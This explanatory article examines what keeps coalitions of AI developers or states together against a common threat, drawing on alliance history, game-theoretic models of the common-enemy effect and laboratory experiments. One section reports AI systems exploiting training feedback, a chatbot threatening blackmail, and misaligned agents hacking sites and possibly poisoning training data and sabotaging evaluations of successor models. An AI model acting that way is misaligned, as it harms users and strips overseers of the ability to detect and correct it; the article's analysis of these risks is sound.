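# What keeps a coalition of AI developers or states cohesive under a shared external threat

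## What a coalition is and how its cohesion can be judged

Rivals sometimes cooperate because something outside threatens them all. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together in the Second World War, although the Americans and British had distrusted the Soviets before the war and became their adversaries soon after. Political scientists have studied such coalitions for decades, mostly among states and in wartime. More recently, people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked why companies that compete for the same customers and engineers, or states that compete for military advantage, would hold together against a danger from AI, and for how long.

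Past military alliances give a rough idea of how long coalitions last. *Alliances* (Duffield, 2012) draws on a database in which about 263 defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average. The standard deviation was 13.1 years, so the average says little about any single pact. The true average is also higher, because at least 42 of the pacts were still in force when the data ended. Of the 14 purely offensive alliances, only four lasted more than two years. This fits the idea that a shared danger binds rivals for longer than a shared prospect of gain, though the sample is small and an offensive pact may end simply because the attack is over.

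### Coalitions, alliances and cohesion

A coalition is a set of separate actors, here companies or states, that act together for a shared purpose while keeping their own interests. An alliance is a coalition that rests on a formal promise. Scholars have used the words loosely. Duffield points out that the American political scientist Stephen Walt once counted any formal or informal security cooperation between states as an alliance, and later narrowed the term to a commitment of mutual military support against an outside actor. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, Wolford defines an alliance as a promise about a future crisis, which the members may or may not keep, and a coalition as states threatening or using force together in a current one. Coalition partners therefore need no treaty. They also need not all be states. By Military Strategy Magazine's definitions, non-state actors can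 join a wartime coalition but not an alliance. "Coalition" is therefore the better word for AI companies, which can act together but cannot conclude a treaty.

*Cohesion Deconstructed* (Feldmann, 2018), a German army officer's study of why alliances fail, defines cohesion as members' ability to agree on goals, strategy and tactics, and to coordinate their actions towards them. The definition goes back to Holsti, Hopmann and Sullivan, and Troutman (2020) uses a similar one. But agreement is a poor measure of cohesion, because outsiders mostly see what governments say they agree on, and allies who agreed on paper often fail to act. Troutman cites studies in which allies fulfilled their obligations between 25 and 75 percent of the time. George Liska, an alliance theorist whom Feldmann also draws on, described cohesion in 1962 as "staying together despite setbacks", which outsiders can observe.

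Cohesion, then, is the degree to which members do four observable things:

- They stay in the coalition, including when it goes badly.
- They pay, which means bearing their share of the cost in money, effort or forgone advantage.
- They comply with joint decisions, even those they argued against.
- They refuse side deals, meaning separate bargains between one member and the threat.

The *Declaration by United Nations* (1942), signed by twenty-six governments including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, put much of this in writing. Each government pledged its "full resources, military or economic" to the war and promised to cooperate with the other signatories and not to make a separate armistice or peace. Other nations could join if they too gave material help. The pledge covered only enemies with which a government was already at war, so the Soviet Union, which stayed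 at peace with Japan until August 1945, had no obligations under it in the Pacific war.

A member can pass one test of cohesion and fail another. Spain failed the simplest test in April 2004, when its prime minister announced an immediate withdrawal from the American-led coalition in Iraq. Mello's *Paths towards Coalition Defection* treats this as one of several cases of democracies leaving that war. France's case is less clear-cut, because in the 1960s it left the joint military structures of NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949, but remained a member.

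Sharing burdens causes friction even between partners who face the same enemy at close range. Britain and France clashed on the Western Front of the First World War over how to divide effort, territory and casualties. Wolford considers such quarrels normal, because joining a coalition imposes burdens, those burdens fall unevenly, and partners expect compensation for their help.

Side deals are the hardest to see, because a member can make one without leaving the coalition. In 1879 Germany promised Austria-Hungary support against a Russian attack. In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, signed the secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, in which each side promised to stay neutral if a third party attacked the other. Germany was still allied with Austria-Hungary, but it now had a private agreement with the power that the alliance guarded against. Feldmann's definition of defection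 would cover this, since it includes any "interaction with common adversaries". Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because it would count all diplomatic talks with the enemy as defection. The test should be whether one member gets terms for itself that the others do not have.

Public agreement passes none of the four tests. Suppose the heads of two rival AI companies declare that the industry ought to slow down, as several did in 2026, but both companies keep training their next models at the same speed as before. Neither company has joined anything it could leave. They gave up nothing by making the declaration, they have no joint decision to obey, and neither has ruled out a separate bargain. Wolford distinguishes diplomatic support from military cooperation on similar grounds, though he does not dismiss diplomatic support, because an international institution's approval can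 reassure states that would otherwise suspect the coalition's leader of wanting to expand.

Members' conduct can also be misleading evidence of cohesion. Wolford borrows the political scientist Robert Keohane's idea of cooperation as "mutual adjustment", in which partners do things they otherwise would not. Keohane calls it harmony when each partner would have done the same thing anyway, and in that case the coalition is not changing anyone's behavior. A company that delays a model because the model is not ready has not adjusted for the other members, even if the delay matches a joint pledge. Each test therefore requires comparing what a member did with what it would have done alone, and the latter is often a guess when companies keep their plans secret.

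### What makes something threatening

Walt pointed out in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that the great coalitions of the twentieth century do not fit balance of power, the older theory of alliances, which predicts that states will join together against the strongest state. In the Second World War the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, but Britain, France, West Germany and Japan spent the Cold War on the American side. If strength alone frightened states, these four should have sided with the Soviet Union.

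Walt's alternative is balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states combine against the most threatening state. How threatening a state is depends on its total power, its geographical proximity, its offensive capability and the intentions that others perceive in it. The Soviet Union had less total power than the United States, but it was close to Western Europe and Japan, had massive ground forces and had an ideology hostile to theirs. In Duffield's account of the theory, this is enough to explain why they allied with the United States. A state that opposes the threatening side is balancing, while one that joins it in the hope of being spared or sharing in the spoils is bandwagoning.

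Walt tested the theory on the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and concluded that threat explained them better than power did. The evidence is moderate, because the cases are few, Walt interpreted them himself, and he concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure. Duffield adds that it is not always obvious which state others will see as a threat, and that this may depend on the domestic politics of the states involved. Circular reasoning is also a real danger. If the only sign that states felt threatened is that they formed an alliance, the threat explains nothing, so an analyst needs separate evidence of what they feared and when.

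Perceived intentions are the least solid of the four factors. According to Walt, the response to Nazi Germany was slow while Hitler's ultimate aims were unclear. A coalition member may also have its own reasons to keep a perception of hostile intentions alive. Early in the Cold War, the French executive director of the World Bank remarked that Europe had "this indispensable Communist scare" to thank for a tremendous American effort, and that it had better keep the scare up.

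### Collective defence and collective security

A coalition against an outsider practises collective defence. In collective security, the members agree on common rules and act together against any one of them that breaks them. Dinstein (2012), in *Collective security*, calls collective defence "extroverted" and collective security "introverted", and adds that a state or a group of states may defend itself at its own discretion, while collective security depends on a decision by a central body.

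The League of Nations, set up after the First World War, was meant to work in the inward way. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations counted as having committed an act of war against all the others, and they had to cut off trade and finance with it. The League's Council expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. Just over two years later, the Soviet Union signed the Declaration by United Nations as a partner against an outside enemy. The same state can be an offender under one arrangement and a valued member of the other.

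An agreement among AI developers to limit what each of them builds would be an inward arrangement, whatever its members called it. They would have to monitor one another and accept rulings against themselves, which they would not need to do if they were only pooling their strength against an outsider.

### Two dangers from AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's law SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on those with gross revenues above $500 million a year. A fixed threshold dates quickly, so the law requires a state department to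 recommend every year whether to change it.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly against their efforts to correct it. Developers train AI systems rather than specifying their behavior line by line. Part of this training rewards outputs that score well, and a system can learn ways of earning the score that nobody wanted. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback in this way. The report also describes a case of misalignment in which an early version of a leading chatbot produced messages threatening to blackmail, hack and expose a user, which nobody had intended. According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

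A misaligned AI system can still be controllable. For example, a company can withdraw or retrain a chatbot that misbehaves. Loss of control occurs when such measures no longer work, though official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

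*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses "handoff" to mean putting AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in charge of AI research. Misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. If such agents built the next generation of models, they could pass on their misalignment, for instance by poisoning training data, and sabotage the evaluations meant to detect it. Each successor would then be more capable than the last and no better aligned, though this cycle is still a forecast.

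Writers on AI policy put forward two dangers as the common threat, a rival state that leads in AI and an AI system that nobody controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the rival state. In their scheme, which they compare to nuclear deterrence, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect preventive sabotage by its rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, starts from the uncontrolled system. Its paper *The Coalition* (2025) proposes an agreement against superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and likens it to historical coalitions of former enemies who faced an urgent mutual threat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also of MIRI, want the United States and China to lead that coalition, with verification because the two do not trust each other. *AI Governance to Avoid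 Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists both loss of control and war between great powers as catastrophic risks, along with misuse and authoritarian lock-in. The three MIRI works come from one team with a settled view of the danger, so they represent a single viewpoint, and the coalition they propose does not yet exist.

An AI system far ahead of all others could create two threats, a dominant rival state and a system that no one controls. It would give the state that controls it power over its rivals, and if that state lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including that state. The two threats call for different coalitions. If the threat is a rival state, American developers belong with Washington and its allies, with China outside, and Chinese developers belong with Beijing, with the United States outside. Against an uncontrolled system, the United States, China and their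 companies all belong together. A government that fears the rival most will want its developers to hurry, which leaves them less time to make their systems controllable. One that fears the system most will want them to slow down, and will need a way to know whether the rival has slowed down too.

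## How a common threat changes the payoff from cooperating

Whatever the threat, each coalition member can save money or effort by relying on the protection the others provide. Economists call this free riding. Fear alone does not prevent it. A government can be terrified of an epidemic and still hope that its neighbours will pay for the vaccines.

Groups often cooperate more when their members face the same enemy or danger, which researchers call the common-enemy effect. One psychological explanation is that members come to care more about each other. Game theorists offer another explanation that doesn't require anyone's feelings to change. The threat alters what each member gains by helping and loses by free riding, and selfish members respond to the new incentives. If this explanation is right, a threat could hold together companies or states even if they continue to dislike each other.

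### A shared resource with two defenders

*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) sets out the simplest model. Two members share a resource worth V to each. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to protect its own part at a cost of C. One attack then hits one of the two parts. Both members keep the full V if that part is protected, and both lose the whole resource if it is not. The paper's examples include a coastline on which a flood in one country reaches the next, and a price-fixing cartel that collapses if the authorities audit the one firm that was careless with its files.

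They assume that C is less than V and V is less than 2C, so protection is worth having but expensive. Let V be 10 and C be 6. What member A receives depends on both members' choices and on what kind of threat they face:

| Threat | Both defend | Only A defends | Only B defends | Neither defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind natural threat | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Attacker who picks the target | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

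B's payoffs are the same with the letters swapped.

A storm is a blind threat, equally likely to hit either part. When only A defends, the resource survives half the time, so each member gets 5 on average, but defending takes 6 from A's payoff. Suppose A expects B to defend. A gets 4 by defending and 5 by doing nothing. If A expects B to do nothing, A gets −1 by defending and 0 by doing nothing. Free riding is better in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

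An intelligent attacker strikes whichever part is undefended. If only A defends, the attacker strikes B's part, and the 6 that A spent is wasted. B no longer gains from free riding either, because it gets 0, whereas a storm would have left it with 5 on average. Each therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two stable outcomes, one where both defend and one where neither does. Such a game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

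For any given set of defences, an attacker who chooses the target does at least as much damage as a storm. The members may still end up better off facing the attacker, because it punishes whoever fails to defend and so unintentionally enforces cooperation. De Jaegher and Hoyer call the attacker's knowledge of the defences a "poisoned gift". According to a later version of the work, *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014), the attacker enforces cooperation only if the defenders move first and visibly and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random, because members would free ride again if it could strike as randomly as a storm.

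Economists call defence against such an attacker a weakest-link good, because the smallest effort decides the result. Against a storm, each member's effort adds separately to the total. The difference grows with the size of the coalition. With five members and the same V and C, one member's protection matters only if the storm hits that member, which happens one time in five, so it is worth 2 on average and costs 6. If the other four defend, a free rider gets 8, against 4 for defending. If the five face an attacker instead, the lone free rider gets nothing.

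### How much trust mutual defence needs

An attacker makes mutual defence possible, but A still has to decide whether to rely on B. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will defend. If A defends, it loses the full C and gains V only if B defends too, so defending yields pV − C on average. Doing nothing yields 0. A should therefore defend only if p is greater than C/V, which is 0.6 here. Against a storm, A does better by 1 if it free rides, whatever p is, so no amount of trust in B makes cooperating worthwhile.

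In this version of the game, V is less than 2C, so the threshold of trust, C/V, is always more than one half. A member that thinks its partner is equally likely to defend or not should therefore leave its own part unprotected, even though it knows that mutual defence is best for both.

Larger coalitions need more reliable members, because the attacker succeeds if even one member fails to defend. Suppose that each of the other members defends with probability r, independently of the rest. In a coalition of n members, a member will defend only if the chance that all the others do, r^(n − 1), exceeds C/V. If C/V is 0.6, each of the others must be about 88 percent reliable in a coalition of five and about 94 percent reliable in a coalition of ten. Five members who considered each other 80 percent reliable would not defend, since the chance of all four others defending would be only 41 percent.

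Cooperation is easier if two of the assumptions are relaxed. First, the other four members may not act independently. If they always act together, for example because they follow the same leader, a 60 percent chance that they defend is enough, however many they are. Second, members may be able to see each other's choices. If A visibly defends first, B gets 4 by defending and 0 by not defending, so A needs to trust only that B understands its own interest. Seeing A's choice would not help against a storm, because B would rely on A's protection and take the 5. Inspections and other ways of showing that a member has contributed are therefore much more useful in a stag hunt than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

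Members may also be unsure which kind of threat they face. De Jaegher and Hoyer model a threat that may be either blind or intelligent, and show that mutual defence can survive as long as the probability of a blind threat is below 2(V − C)/V, which is 80 percent in the example. The trust needed rises well before that point. If the two kinds of threat are equally likely, A must be 70 percent sure that B will defend, and if the probability of a blind threat is 80 percent, A must be certain. De Jaegher and Hoyer conclude that even a government with its citizens' interests at heart may prefer not to tell them that a danger is purely natural. The French director of the World Bank similarly advised Europe to keep up its Communist scare.

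### When an enemy makes cooperation worse

The common-enemy effect does not always hold, even in this model. It fails, for example, when protection is cheap. If C falls to 4, each member defends against a storm whatever the other does, because its own protection is worth 5 on average. Against an attacker, a member who defends alone achieves nothing, so neither has reason to defend unless the other does. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of householders in a row of adjoining houses. If fires start by accident, a cheap alarm is worth buying even if nobody else has one. If an arsonist picks houses without alarms, and one fire spreads to the whole row, a single owner's alarm is wasted money.

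They describe mutual neglect as the less risky of the two outcomes in this case too, but that does not follow from their payoffs. With C at 4 and V at 10, A needs to be only 40 percent sure that B will defend, so a member that has no idea what its partner will do, and therefore assumes even odds, should defend. Two members can still get stuck in mutual neglect, but they need only moderate confidence in each other to avoid it.

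An enemy can also lead members to spend too much on defence when each is mostly guarding its own property. Suppose two householders each own goods worth 10 and an alarm costs 6. If neither has an alarm, a burglar robs one of the two, and each keeps 5 on average. If both have alarms, each is left with 4. Yet neither can safely remove its alarm while the other keeps one, because the burglar would then rob the house without one. De Jaegher and Hoyer see the same pattern in countries that arm against a common enemy although the fall of one would do little harm to the others. These countries would all be better off without their military spending, even though it looks like a joint effort.

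The remaining exception arises when one member's defences partly protect another. Suppose a strike on B destroys only half the resource as long as A is defending. With V at 10 and C at 6, one member will now defend alone against a storm, for an average net gain of 1.5. Against an attacker, defending alone yields −1 and free riding on the other's defence yields 5, the same payoffs as in the original prisoner's dilemma. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of an expensive missile shield that covers two countries. One country may build it against meteorites, but neither will build it against an enemy.

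A common enemy therefore sustains cooperation that would otherwise fail when members defend something they share, no member can make up for another's neglect, and protection is costly. AI developers guarding their models against a hostile intelligence service might meet these conditions if a single stolen model endangered all of them. If a theft mainly hurt the company that suffered it, they would be more like the householders with their alarms.

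### Rising danger and other explanations

Before De Jaegher and Hoyer, the biologists Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin proposed a model in 1992 that does not require an intelligent enemy. De Jaegher and Hoyer summarise it by comparing what an individual gains by acting when its partner acts with what it gains by acting when its partner does not. The model assumes that the first gain is larger. In a prisoner's dilemma both gains are negative, so nobody acts. As the environment becomes harsher, both gains rise, and the first becomes positive before the second.

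Hardship can reduce how much individuals need to trust each other before they cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an individual's gain from acting rather than not acting is −2 if its partner also acts and −5 if it acts alone, and that each step of hardship adds 1 to both. After three steps the gains are 1 and −2, so the game is a stag hunt, and an individual should act only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to act. After four steps, that threshold falls to one-third. After six steps the gains are 4 and 1, so each individual acts whatever it expects of the other. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because each acts for its own sake and helps the other incidentally.

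On this account, a coalition that falls apart under a mild danger might hold under a severe one, even if relations between its members do not improve. This assumes that greater danger makes action more valuable, which is plausible for animals facing predators but not always true of governments. A state close to defeat may gain more by giving up than by fighting on. The severity of the danger may also depend on the enemy's choices. In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017), an attacker chooses how many attacks to make.

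The two models disagree about natural dangers. Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin would expect a bad enough drought to produce cooperation, while in De Jaegher and Hoyer's main case the threat has to choose its victims. Both belong to what De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, a survey of the literature, treats as one strand of explanation, in which the threat makes each member's effort more critical. The survey distinguishes this from three others:

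- Experimenters have studied a behavioral effect of interaction between groups, in which people cooperate more with their own side.
- Some theorists model the effect as a contest in which several players form a coalition against another.
- Others formalize the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, through social relations, through players who care about each other's payoffs, or through the reputations that players acquire in repeated dealings.

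These explanations imply different behaviour from rivals. In the contest models, one member can help another out of self-interest. De Jaegher and Hoyer describe a model by Kovenock and Roberson in which two players each fight the same opponent on separate battlefields. The richer player may give some of its resources to the poorer one, and both can end up better off. The defence game has no such transfers between members, where all are equal and each defends its own part.

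An enemy may also make connections between members more valuable. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, study players who can form costly links with each other, knowing that an enemy may cut those links or remove players. When links are expensive, introducing the enemy can stabilize efficient networks that would otherwise be unstable. De Jaegher and Hoyer explain the intuition behind an earlier version: when there is an enemy, a link both carries information and makes the network harder to break.

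### Experiments with competing groups

In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) tested something close to weakest-link defence. They divided 210 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona into groups of seven. In each of ten rounds, every student secretly chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each student earned 130 points if everyone chose 7, and 70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10.

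The same trust calculation applies here. If either all six others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1, a student does better by choosing 7 than 1 only when the chance that all six choose 7 is above one half. Each of them must then be about 89 percent likely to choose 7. Because the students could not talk to each other, groups playing on their own predictably did badly. Their average effort fell from 5.6 at the start to 2.6 by the last round.

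Other groups played against a rival group. The group with the higher minimum received its normal payment and the other received nothing, while a tie halved the payment for both. Average effort in these groups began at nearly the same level, 5.7, but was still 5.3 in the tenth round. Their average minimum, which matters more for a weakest-link good, rose from 3.2 to 4.1, while in the groups without competition it fell from 3.0 to 2.2. Knowing about another group was not enough to keep effort high, since students who saw another group's minimum each round but did not compete with it ended with an average effort of only 2.4.

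The rivalry also removed the safe choice. A student playing without a rival could always secure 70 points by choosing 1. Against a rival, a group with a minimum of 1 could at best tie, so choosing 1 brought either 35 points or nothing. Bornstein and colleagues ran another treatment with 70 new students that restored the safe choice by giving both groups their normal payments and the winners a bonus. Average effort over the ten rounds was 4.5, compared with 5.3 under the harsher rule and 3.5 in the groups that had information but no rivalry. The advantage over the information-only groups was statistically weak (p < 0.06, one-tailed), and the advantage in the last-round minimum was not significant. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from removing the safe choice.

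Groups also varied widely around these averages. In three of the twelve groups under the harsher rule, all seven members were choosing 7 by the last round. Both groups in one rival pair finished with averages below 4. Facing an opponent made good coordination more likely, but some groups still failed to coordinate well.

Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, asked whether an opponent is needed to increase cooperation. A group competing for a prize must beat the other group's total, and having a threshold to reach can make contributing worthwhile even without an opponent. They ran four studies with 2,828 online participants in groups of ten. Each participant received 30 units, worth one cent each, and decided once how many to give to the group. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the ten members.

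In their first study, participants with no prize to win gave 52 percent of their units. Those competing with another group for a prize of 10 units per member gave 65 percent. A third set of participants could win the same prize by giving more than another group had given earlier, without taking anything from that group. They gave 70 percent, which was not significantly different from what the competing groups gave. The second study added a condition with no other group, in which a random number set the target. Participants gave 71 percent in that condition, 72 percent under competition, and 54 percent with no prize. The same pattern appeared when participants without a prize were also told a typical total to aim for, and when the prize was only symbolic.

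Majolo and Romero (2018), in *Commentary: No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that every competition in nature contains a threshold, since a competitor always has to outdo someone. They argue that separating competition from thresholds in a laboratory therefore tells us little about how cooperation evolved. They may be right about evolution, but their objection does not show that present-day coalitions need an enemy. If a target motivates cooperation as well as an opponent does, governments could in principle unite against a danger that has no will of its own, provided they know how much total effort will avert it.

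That proviso is demanding. Suppose ten countries can each give up to 20 units, and each will lose 40 if the total falls short of a danger point of 150. If the other nine have given 135, the tenth should give the remaining 15 to avoid losing 40. Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The same 15 units reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 15 percentage points, which is worth 6 units to the tenth country. It will keep its 15 units, although giving them would have been worth 60 to the ten countries together. An uncertain danger point has the same effect as a blind storm in the defence game, because no member can expect its own contribution to be decisive.

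In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether groups would contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When participants knew the danger point, fear of crossing it turned the problem into one of coordination, and groups usually avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but uncertainty about where the danger point lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. A coalition may therefore agree that a disaster would be terrible and still fail to prevent it if its members do not know how much restraint is enough.

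A more recent experiment had neither a prize nor a target. Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi (2025), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a working paper, reported that competition with another pair raised cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 16 percentage points, although winning earned the players no money. The 2026 journal version, *Unity Through Rivalry* by Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, gives more modest results. The 94 participants in Nice played in pairs, and after each round the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing again. In the first round of each new pairing, 39 percent of choices were cooperative without a rival pair and 55 percent with one. Over all rounds the figures were 31 and 36 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

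The overall gap grew to almost 10 percentage points in the last quarter of decisions. Stringhi and colleagues also estimated the players' strategies. The share who always defected fell from 38 to 23 percent, while the share who cooperated until their partner defected, and then never again, rose from 6 to 19 percent. An unforgiving strategy increases what a player loses by betraying a partner, but it also means that one defection ends the cooperation for good. The rivalry seems to have made players more willing to start cooperating, with less effect on whether they continued.

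Their explanation is that players take a small pleasure in winning. By standard theory, cooperation in this game can be stable if the chance of another round is at least 72 percent, but it is the less risky choice only if that chance is at least about 82 percent. The experiment used 75 percent, so cooperation could be stable but was still the riskier choice. If players place even a modest value on winning, both thresholds fall, and if they value it enough, the second can fall below 75 percent. Stringhi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that players feel this pleasure, and they acknowledge that group identity could produce a similar pattern.

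### From the laboratory to states and firms

Experiments can isolate the effect of a rival better than the history of alliances can, because researchers can choose at random which groups face one. If those groups then cooperate more than groups without a rival, the rival is probably the reason. The experiments also support game theorists' main claim, that changing the payoffs can lead people to cooperate even when they have no other reason to care about each other.

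None of the experiments by Bornstein, Jordan and Stringhi and their colleagues tests the most distinctive part of the defence game, an attacker who looks for the member who has not contributed. Their participants faced a competitor or a target. The claim that an intelligent enemy unites people better than a danger with no intent therefore rests mainly on theory here, and Jordan and colleagues' results with random targets give some reason to doubt it.

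Participants in these games were also more generous than their payoffs required. In Jordan and colleagues' game, a participant who gave 10 units lost 8 after the group's return, so they could profit only if the gift secured the 10-unit prize. Giving 15 units meant losing 12, more than the prize was worth. Yet participants gave more than half of their 30 units even when there was no prize. Companies and governments may be less generous, because they answer to shareholders and voters and have far more than 30 cents at stake. But unlike Bornstein's students, they can talk, watch each other and sign agreements before committing themselves, which should help a great deal in a stag hunt. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters more.

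ProSocial World's *Does Conflict Drive Cooperation?* (2017) describes an experiment that Gneezy and Fessler ran before, during and after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. During the war, participants were more willing to pay to punish people who contributed little and to reward those who contributed much. The threat was real and violent, but the experiment is limited evidence about coalitions of states or AI developers, because the participants were individuals playing for small sums and already belonged to one society. Allied governments start with much less in common, and competing companies with even less.

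The defence game assumes that everyone knows what the resource is worth, what protecting it requires and who the attacker is. Real members may disagree about all of these, and a member that doubts the danger will assign a lower V to the resource and therefore need more trust before it contributes. Perhaps the most serious gap is that De Jaegher and Hoyer's attacker cannot offer one member safety in exchange for abandoning the other, because any successful strike destroys the resource for both. If an enemy can spare one member and ruin the rest, each member has to wonder whether its partners are already negotiating. The game therefore covers only one of the four tests of cohesion, whether members contribute.

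## Why allies under the same threat still distrust each other

A coalition member may fear that a partner will stay out of a fight when the member needs help, or that the partner will draw it into a fight it never wanted. Writers on alliances call the first fear abandonment and the second entrapment. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that easing one fear tends to increase the other.

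### How a promise changes an ally's behaviour

Suppose that, before the First World War, Russia is quarrelling with Austria-Hungary and asks its ally France for support. If France firmly promises to fight, Russia has less reason to fear desertion or to seek separate terms. But Russia can then be more stubborn, and France can no longer restrain it by threatening to stay out, because Russia would not believe the threat. France is therefore more likely to fight over a quarrel that is not its own. If France stays vague, Russia has to be more careful, but it may also conclude that France will not fight and seek separate terms.

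A firm promise to an ally may also deter the opponent, or it may convince the opponent that its enemies are closing in and lead it to arm and tighten its own alliances. A state therefore wants to restrain its ally without alienating it, and to deter its opponent without provoking it. According to Snyder, a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more over its opponent.

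Snyder's main example is Britain in the decade before 1914. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure the Germans. In the 1914 crisis, he did not warn Germany clearly until it was too late to affect its decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have averted the war. *Alliance System 1914* (Kronenbitter, 2019) argues that leaders took greater risks because they were unsure whether their alliances would hold, and rejects the older view that rigid alliances caused the war.

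The dilemma is weaker when allies have nowhere else to go. Snyder thought this was a major reason conflict persisted within NATO in the early 1980s. With the world divided between two superpowers, Western Europe was unlikely to change sides, so its governments could disagree with Washington without putting the alliance at much risk. Open quarrelling is therefore poor evidence that a coalition is about to break up.

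Snyder's model assumes that no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others' intentions. When a state has clearly shown itself to be expansionist, an alliance against it is no longer self-defeating in the way the model describes. Once all the members are at war with that state, they also fear entrapment much less, but they still fear that a partner will make a separate peace.

### Why large allies pay more

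Allies also resent each other over money. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, although Luxembourg was much closer to the Soviet army. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that such differences could arise without any difference in moral character. It treated an alliance's defence as a public good, meaning that it protects every member no matter who pays for it.

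Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imaginary country called Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence alone, and its smaller ally, Little Atlantis, would buy 4. If both kept buying these amounts as allies, they would share 14 units, and neither would think the last few worth their cost. Big Atlantis therefore cuts its spending until the total is 10. Little Atlantis still has more than the 4 units it wanted, so it buys none, and Big Atlantis pays for all 10. The split is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on extra defence, but the larger ally still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

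Big Atlantis also cannot easily force its partner to pay. It values the defence too highly to stop providing it, and the enemy would become stronger if it let Little Atlantis fall. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the alliance as a whole spends too little, because each member weighs the cost of another unit of defence against only its own benefit.

They tested the theory on the 14 NATO members for which they had figures. Larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage on defence, with a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49. But the result depends heavily on individual countries. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant, while without Portugal, a small country that was fighting an independence movement in Angola, it rises to 0.73. The figures are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it.

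Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for one exception, all-out war, in which a country in extreme danger might not cut its own spending when its allies help. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more protection. A severe threat can therefore make burden sharing fairer, although in their model total spending would still be too small.

### When rivals contribute more than friends

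Suspicion between allies can also increase what they contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country which might one day fight its ally has a private reason to keep a larger army. The alliance then has more troops, though they are less well coordinated. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) presents a formal model of this idea.

The model has three players, who divide their resources between production and fighting. Two of them ally against the third. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the total fighting effort, and if the allies win, they divide the loser's remaining resources in proportion to what each contributed. Niou and Zeigler then add a probability, v, that the alliance collapses and all three players fight each other.

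If the three players are equally strong and the allies are certain to stay together, each ally commits about 30 percent of its resources to fighting, and together they win 44 percent of the time. If v is one half, each commits about 46 percent and they win 56 percent of the time. The danger from the partner discourages free riding, because an ally that neglected its defences would be exposed if its partner turned on it.

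The effect is much larger when the allies are unequal. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the stronger ally has 46 percent of all resources, the weaker ally 29 percent and the enemy 25 percent. Their formulas imply that with no risk of collapse, the stronger ally commits about 37 percent of its resources and the weaker one only about 1 percent, much like Little Atlantis. When v is one half, the stronger ally commits about 35 percent and the weaker one about 45 percent. The weaker ally has to prepare in case it faces its stronger partner alone, which lets the stronger partner contribute slightly less.

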